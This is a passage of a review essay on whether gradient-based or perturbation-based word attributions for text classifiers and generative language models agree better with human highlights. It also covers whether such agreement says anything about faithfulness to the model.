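Changing the classifier can change which kind of method leads, but in this study it does so only where the differences are small. On Movie Reviews, the gradient-based methods lead on BERT and the LSTM, whereas LIME and Shapley sampling lead on the CNN. LIME's lead over the plain gradient on the CNN is only 0.010, and all the CNN scores are close to the chance level of 0.079.

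### Agreement without training

Atanasova and colleagues also computed attributions for classifiers with random weights. Such a classifier has learned nothing about the task, so one might expect its word scores to match the highlights no better than chance. That is roughly true of the perturbation-based methods, which stay within 0.033 of the chance level in all nine combinations of dataset and architecture. The plain gradient often does not, as its MAP on untrained classifiers shows:

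| Dataset | Random scores | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.297 | 0.255 | 0.339 | 0.410 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.106 |
| Tweets | 0.573 | 0.498 | 0.596 | 0.546 |

On e-SNLI, the plain gradient of an untrained LSTM scores 0.410, which is 0.113 above chance. Some of its agreement with people must therefore come from the architecture or the pre-trained word embeddings. One possible cause is word position, because an LSTM processes a text word by word and words near the end can have more influence on its final state. If annotators highlight more words in the second sentence of each pair, this would raise the agreement even without training. On the tweets, which have no second sentence, the untrained LSTM scores slightly below chance.

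The plain gradient's lead over LIME on the LSTM is not evidence that it is better at finding what the network has learned. On e-SNLI, it leads LIME by 0.073 after training, but it already led by 0.101 before training. On Movie Reviews, training raises the plain gradient's score only from 0.106 to 0.108, and the LSTM was also a poor classifier of reviews, with an F1 of 0.57.

With BERT, by contrast, the plain gradient's score on e-SNLI starts below chance and rises by 0.360 with training, while Occlusion's rises by 0.245. So the architecture alone cannot explain why gradients do so well there.

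An untrained BERT lacks both pre-training and training on the task, so this comparison can't separate their effects. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* describes a related test with BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both. The test keeps a trained classifier's encoder and randomizes only the layers on top, which turn the encoder's output into a label. The table shows how much the top 25% of tokens overlap, measured by intersection-over-union and averaged over four datasets and four encoders. The gradient-based methods use the L2 norm. Two random selections would overlap by about 0.14.

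| Method | Two trained classifiers | A trained classifier and one with random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Replacing the trained top layers with untrained ones barely changes which tokens the plain gradient selects, but it changes SHAP's selection a lot. Gradients with the L2 norm seem to pick out words that strongly affect the encoder's output, regardless of which label the top layers derive from it. Many of these could be rare or informative words that people also tend to highlight, which would explain why gradients agree with people. This explanation is a guess, because the encoder may already have learned the task before the top layers were replaced, and the test involves no human highlights.

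### Random starting points, accuracy and further training

The same table shows that explanations of individual texts depend on the random starting point. For two classifiers with the same training data and nearly identical predictions, the tokens selected by the plain gradient have an overlap of 0.68, so about a fifth of them differ. For Integrated Gradients, more than a quarter differ. One possible reason is that reviews are redundant, so two classifiers can rely on different words and reach the same label.

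Average agreement with people is much more stable. In the study by Atanasova and colleagues, the standard deviation over five training runs was rarely above 0.015. The main exception is the LSTM on the tweets, with 0.034 for Shapley sampling and 0.025 for LIME, so it is uncertain which of those two methods ranks higher in that case. Random starting points may explain a disagreement about one text, but not a gap of 0.08 or more over thousands of texts.

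Attributions for more accurate classifiers often match human highlights better, but not always. Atanasova and colleagues write that the MAP for the CNN and the LSTM is always lower than for BERT. But in their own results on the tweets, the plain gradient reaches 0.815 on the CNN, while the best result on BERT is 0.774, even though BERT was the more accurate classifier, with an F1 of 0.78 against 0.73. On e-SNLI, attributions for the CNN also match the highlights better than those for the LSTM, although the CNN is slightly less accurate.

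Talukdar and colleagues' results suggest that a model's accuracy has little effect on whether Integrated Gradients or SHAP matches human highlights better. Accuracy rises from 0.67 for BERT to 0.69 for RoBERTa and 0.76 for ADV-RoBERTa, and both methods agree better with the highlights. Integrated Gradients' lead in area under the precision-recall curve shrinks only from 0.09 to 0.08 to 0.07. They also trained ADV-RoBERTa with four strengths of the term that removes information about the targeted group, and the lead was 0.07 each time. Training RoBERTa to predict human highlights did not change the lead either.

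The lead depends more on the posts and the measure. With BERT, it is 0.14 for posts about women and 0.09 for posts about Arabs. With ADV-RoBERTa, it is 0.08 and 0.07, respectively. For ADV-RoBERTa on posts about Arabs, Integrated Gradients and SHAP tie at 0.36 when measured by overlap instead of area.

### Generative language models

All these classifiers are small by current standards, and most people now use language models that generate text. Researchers can apply attribution methods to these models too. They ask the model to classify a text, then compute attributions for the word it gives as its answer.

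Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, did this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the plain gradient, input × gradient and attention weights with self-explanations, in which the model lists the important words. Each method selected as many words as the annotators had highlighted. The table shows the F1 on 300 e-SNLI pairs before and after fine-tuning on the task. Random selection gives 0.27.

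| Model | Plain gradient, before and after | Input × gradient, before and after | Self-explanation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.46, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.43 | 0.40, 0.35 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35, 0.47 | 0.35, 0.46 | 0.46, 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.41, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.49 | 0.43, 0.30 |

Fayyaz and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved the agreement of both gradient-based methods with human highlights for every model, but made the self-explanations worse. Before fine-tuning, the models were close to guessing on e-SNLI, so there was little correct reasoning for gradients to reflect. For Mistral-7B, the correlation between accuracy and the F1 of input × gradient over ten rounds of training was 0.98. On short biographies, where the models were accurate from the start, the correlations were weaker, from −0.09 to 0.61. A study that explains an inaccurate model may therefore underrate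 gradient-based methods. Fayyaz and colleagues did not test a perturbation-based method, so it's unclear whether low accuracy would reduce its agreement as much.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), which also tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, reports that self-explanations agree with human annotations better on average than attributions do. Attribution methods often gave high scores to punctuation. The results for Llama-2-7B on e-SNLI before fine-tuning also favor self-explanations, so the two studies need not conflict.

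Text length and task also affect self-explanations. Brandl and Eberle, in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the models' self-explanations and human rationales. On English film-review sentences, which average about 20 tokens, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles about forced labour, which average 945 tokens, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48.

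Text length only partly explains the differences in agreement. Within the same collection of news articles, the kappa between people and models was 0.12 to 0.17 when the question was whether employers had abused workers' vulnerability, and 0.27 to 0.41 when it was about physical and sexual violence. Evidence of violence contains clearer keywords. On claims about climate change, with about 200 tokens of evidence per claim, the kappa was 0.12 to 0.24. The three annotators had a kappa of only 0.36 with each other on these claims, so low agreement between people and models is not surprising.

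Brandl and Eberle also computed input × gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation, but used them only to test faithfulness. Formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the text, often received the highest scores, and a comparison with human highlights would have to exclude these tokens.

Newer studies leave the same gap. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compares a gradient with two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation on 60 failures of language models. Both versions beat the gradient on a test that masks tokens to see whether the failure goes away, but the study uses no human highlights. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) covers models that edit a text to change their own answer. Larger models' edits overlap more with human highlights. This method resembles perturbation, but the model chooses which words to change, so some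 of the agreement may come from its general knowledge of language.

None of the studies cited here compares gradient-based and perturbation-based attributions of a generative model with human highlights. The computation required may be one reason, since *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes it as prohibitive for perturbation on generative tasks. This is a serious problem for long answers but not for one-word labels, as occlusion on 300 e-SNLI pairs of about 27 tokens each would need only about 8,000 runs of the model. Outsiders cannot compute gradients for closed models, but they can still remove words from a prompt and see how the answer changes.

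## What agreement with human highlights shows

Researchers disagree about whether matching human highlights better would be a good reason to use one kind of method over the other, even if new studies clearly showed which kind does.

### The case for choosing methods by agreement

Atanasova and colleagues measure agreement with human highlights because they assume that explanations close to human reasoning are easier for users to understand, though they do not test this.

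Human highlights are also convenient for comparing attribution methods. Annotators mark them once, before any method runs, so the look of an explanation can't influence their choices, and anyone can then score a new method with little extra work. Atanasova and colleagues object to having people rate explanations instead, because raters often disagree and tend to favor explanations that look reasonable. Tests of faithfulness have problems too. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls the true answer an open question for deep networks and advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until someone resolves it. It also warns against using plausibility as the only measure.

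Agreement with human highlights might be indirect evidence of faithfulness. An accurate classifier probably relies on many of the words that people rely on, so a method that finds few of them may be missing words the classifier uses.

### The case against

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may trust a prediction that doesn't deserve it, which they call possibly the worst case. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They argue that human labels don't help either, because they reflect what the model should do.

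Classifiers sometimes rely on irrelevant words. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) describes one that learned from its training data to treat "quentin" and "clint" as signs of a positive film review.

Suppose such a classifier labels "Clint stars in a wonderful film" as positive only because of "Clint", and an annotator highlights "wonderful". A perfectly faithful method ranks "Clint" first and gives the other five words a score of zero. With ties broken at random, its expected average precision is 0.29. Random scores would average 0.41, and a method that always ranks sentiment words first would get 1. Judging methods by agreement would therefore favour the one that hides the fault, and would rank even random scores above the faithful explanation. Leaving out misclassified texts would not help, because the classifier labels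 this one correctly.

If such texts are rare, they hardly affect an average over thousands of texts, but they are the ones a developer looking for faults needs to find.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, point out that low agreement can come from a poor explanation method, an inaccurate model, or a model that reasons differently from people. High agreement is also hard to interpret, because the plain gradient can match highlights better than chance even on an untrained network.

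Jacovi and Goldberg went further in a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), and called pursuing plausibility an ethical issue. People who ask for an explanation of an AI decision want to understand it, but plausibility serves to persuade them that the decision was correct.

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, disagree. They use highlights to change how the classifier decides and leave the explanation method alone, so the method isn't trained to produce persuasive explanations. They also cite the view that, between two equally correct explanations, the one closer to human reasoning may be preferable. This is a good defence of training classifiers on highlights, but a weaker one of choosing attribution methods by agreement, because choosing a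 method changes only the explanation, not the classifier. Researchers can use agreement to choose between equally faithful methods, but they first have to show that the methods are equally faithful.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), a paper on explanations from large language models, argues that which of the two to prioritize depends on the use. For debugging a classifier, the case against agreement with human highlights seems much stronger to me.

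### Whether agreement and faithfulness go together

If faithful methods usually agreed with people, agreement could still be used to estimate faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues measured both. The table gives the results of their masking test of faithfulness for BERT, where lower scores are better.

| Method | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
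| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Input × gradient, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

Across all nine versions of the methods they tested on BERT, the rank correlation between agreement and faithfulness is 0.76 on e-SNLI, 0.80 on Movie Reviews and 0.83 on the tweets. That is higher than one might expect from their conclusion that the two properties are separate. However, four of the nine are gradient-based versions with very similar scores, which inflates the correlation. Among the perturbation-based methods on e-SNLI, LIME agrees least with people but is the most faithful. (Shapley sampling's figure there is identical to the one for random scores, down to the standard deviation, so it may be a copying error.)

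The Movie Reviews results are clearer evidence that agreement with human highlights doesn't establish faithfulness. All nine versions match the highlights better than random scores do, but none is clearly more faithful than random scores.

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, also found that the two properties go together, but perturbation-based methods did better instead. They explained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers of film-review sentences, voice-assistant commands and newsgroup posts. Shapley values and LIME beat input × gradient and Integrated Gradients on both properties. On the newsgroup posts with BERT, for example, replacing the words each method ranked highest with padding lowered the predicted probability by 0.89 for Shapley values and 0.69 for LIME, but only by 0.27 for input × gradient and 0.22 for Integrated Gradients.

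Their evidence on plausibility is weaker, because they used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. GPT-4's rankings correlated well with those of a researcher (0.71 to 0.86), but only one researcher was compared. On the two datasets of short texts, Shapley values and LIME shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4. Those texts average only seven to nine words, so four words picked at random would share about half.

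GPT-4 saw only the text and the label, yet on the newsgroup posts its top words mattered more to the classifiers than those of either gradient-based method. So guessing which words are sensible reasons for a label can work well for finding the words an accurate classifier uses. Such guesses can look faithful even though they use no information about the classifier, so they would miss a word like "Clint".

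In both studies, the kind of method that agrees better with human highlights also scores better on faithfulness tests, but the studies differ on which kind that is. Poor settings could explain the difference, since they can reduce both agreement and faithfulness, as using the mean does for input × gradient on e-SNLI.

Resck and colleagues used human highlights to train classifiers to respond more strongly to the highlighted words alone than to random words from the same text, and balanced this goal against ordinary accuracy. With LIME as the explanation method, agreement with the highlights rose in all nine combinations of classifier and dataset, by 0.4 to 7.0 percentage points. The largest gain lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, while the others lowered it by less than one point. They picked the best compromises by hand from test results, so the smallest gains may not be real.

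Agreement rose, but the effect on faithfulness was mixed. The top words alone supported the prediction better in seven of the nine cases, which is unsurprising after training on highlighted words alone. But removing the top words weakened the prediction slightly less in six cases. The experiment used only LIME and SHAP, so it does not show whether the results would differ for gradient-based attributions.

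### When people use the explanations

Resck and colleagues did not run a separate study with people because they considered it redundant with the existing human highlights. Studies that give people a task suggest that a separate study would have added information the highlights don't provide.

Nguyen showed crowd workers film reviews and newsgroup posts with the top 10 or 20 words highlighted, and asked them to guess the output of the classifier, a small feedforward network, even when that output was wrong. The table shows the share of correct guesses.

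| Method | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, signed | 0.851 | 0.790 |
| Word omission (similar to Occlusion) | 0.868 | 0.744 |
| LIME, 5,000 altered texts | 0.851 | 0.761 |
| LIME, 500 altered texts | 0.798 | 0.740 |
| Random words | 0.522 | 0.616 |

Neither kind of method does better on both datasets. Word omission is slightly ahead on the reviews and the gradient on the newsgroup posts. On the reviews, giving LIME more altered texts matters more than the choice between LIME and the gradient. These results fit the overlap studies in which the ranking did not depend on the kind of method, but not Occlusion's near-chance agreement with highlights on film reviews. Nguyen's network was much simpler than BERT, which may have made the effects of single words easier to measure.

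The explanations helped most when the classifier was wrong. For positive reviews that it had labelled negative, workers who saw ten random words guessed its output correctly only 36% of the time, compared with 73% to 78% for the gradient, word omission and LIME with 5,000 altered texts. Yet most workers guessed wrong in the case with "quentin" and "clint". The highlighted words had influenced the classifier, but they could not know that it counted those names towards a positive label.

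Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave people three tasks, using CNN classifiers of product reviews and scientific abstracts. In the first, participants saw explanations of two classifiers and picked the better one. In the second, they guessed the predicted class from the top three words or phrases alone. In the third, they guessed the true class when the classifier was unsure. Scores run from −1 to 1, and confident answers count double.

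| Method | Better classifier: reviews, abstracts | Predicted class: reviews, abstracts | True class: reviews, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.02, 0.03 | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.02, −0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07, −0.03 | 0.65, 0.53 | 0.05, 0.06 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07, 0.12 | 0.26, 0.44 | 0.08, 0.17 |
| Random words | 0.02, −0.11 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.01 |

LIME was best at conveying the predicted class, though its lead over Grad-CAM-Text was statistically significant only on the abstracts. This result favours perturbation, as do the overlap studies where SHAP or LIME did better. But Grad-CAM-Text takes gradients at the CNN's filters instead of the word embeddings, and the study did not include plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

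LIME's success did not carry over to finding the worse classifier, where it scored about zero and no other method did well either. This shows that an explanation can make a prediction look well founded without helping people notice a bad model, as critics of plausibility worry.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, got the opposite result with BERT. They recruited 800 workers to guess the label of film reviews and news items from the top 5 to 40 words, with dots replacing the rest. BERT had correctly classified all 100 texts in each dataset. The scores are weighted averages of the percentage of texts that a majority of workers recognized.

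| Method | Film reviews | News |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Plain gradient | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 76.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 68.1 |
| Input × gradient | 52.1 | 71.5 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 62.9 |
| Random words | 42.9 | 64.1 |

Gradients matched the human highlights best here, as they did on HateXplain in the study by Talukdar and colleagues. Input × gradient's low score on the reviews also fits the overlap results for its signed version. But LIME, the only perturbation-based method, did worse than randomly chosen words, which suggests a problem with its settings. Lu and colleagues used Captum's defaults, which give LIME only 50 altered texts, far too few for texts of up to 256 tokens. In Nguyen's study, LIME with 5,000 altered texts did as well as the gradient on film reviews.

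Lu and colleagues also tested 100 news items that BERT had misclassified, again counting the true label as the right answer. Integrated Gradients' top five words led workers to the true label in 50 cases, and no other method exceeded 29. It is unclear whether a high score is good here, because a faithful explanation of a mistake should point toward the wrong label. A high score may mean that the explanation left out the cause of the mistake.

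Even when people's answers are scored against the classifier's own output, high scores cannot prove that the highlights are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which predictions to trust, but they would learn nothing about how the classifier decides. Tasks like these measure how useful the highlights are, which matters in its own right.

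Two newer studies raise doubts about using single words as the unit of explanation. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) let users group words into larger segments before computing attributions. Participants found the results more useful than those of Partition SHAP and MExGen, two automatic perturbation-based methods.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used MExGen to explain the answers of three open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A separate language model, in place of human participants, then predicted how each model would answer another question about the same passage. Giving the predicting model the most important sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while giving it the most important word changed that share by about one point at most. The study tested no gradient-based method, so it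 is unknown whether gradient-based attributions would show the same difference between words and sentences.
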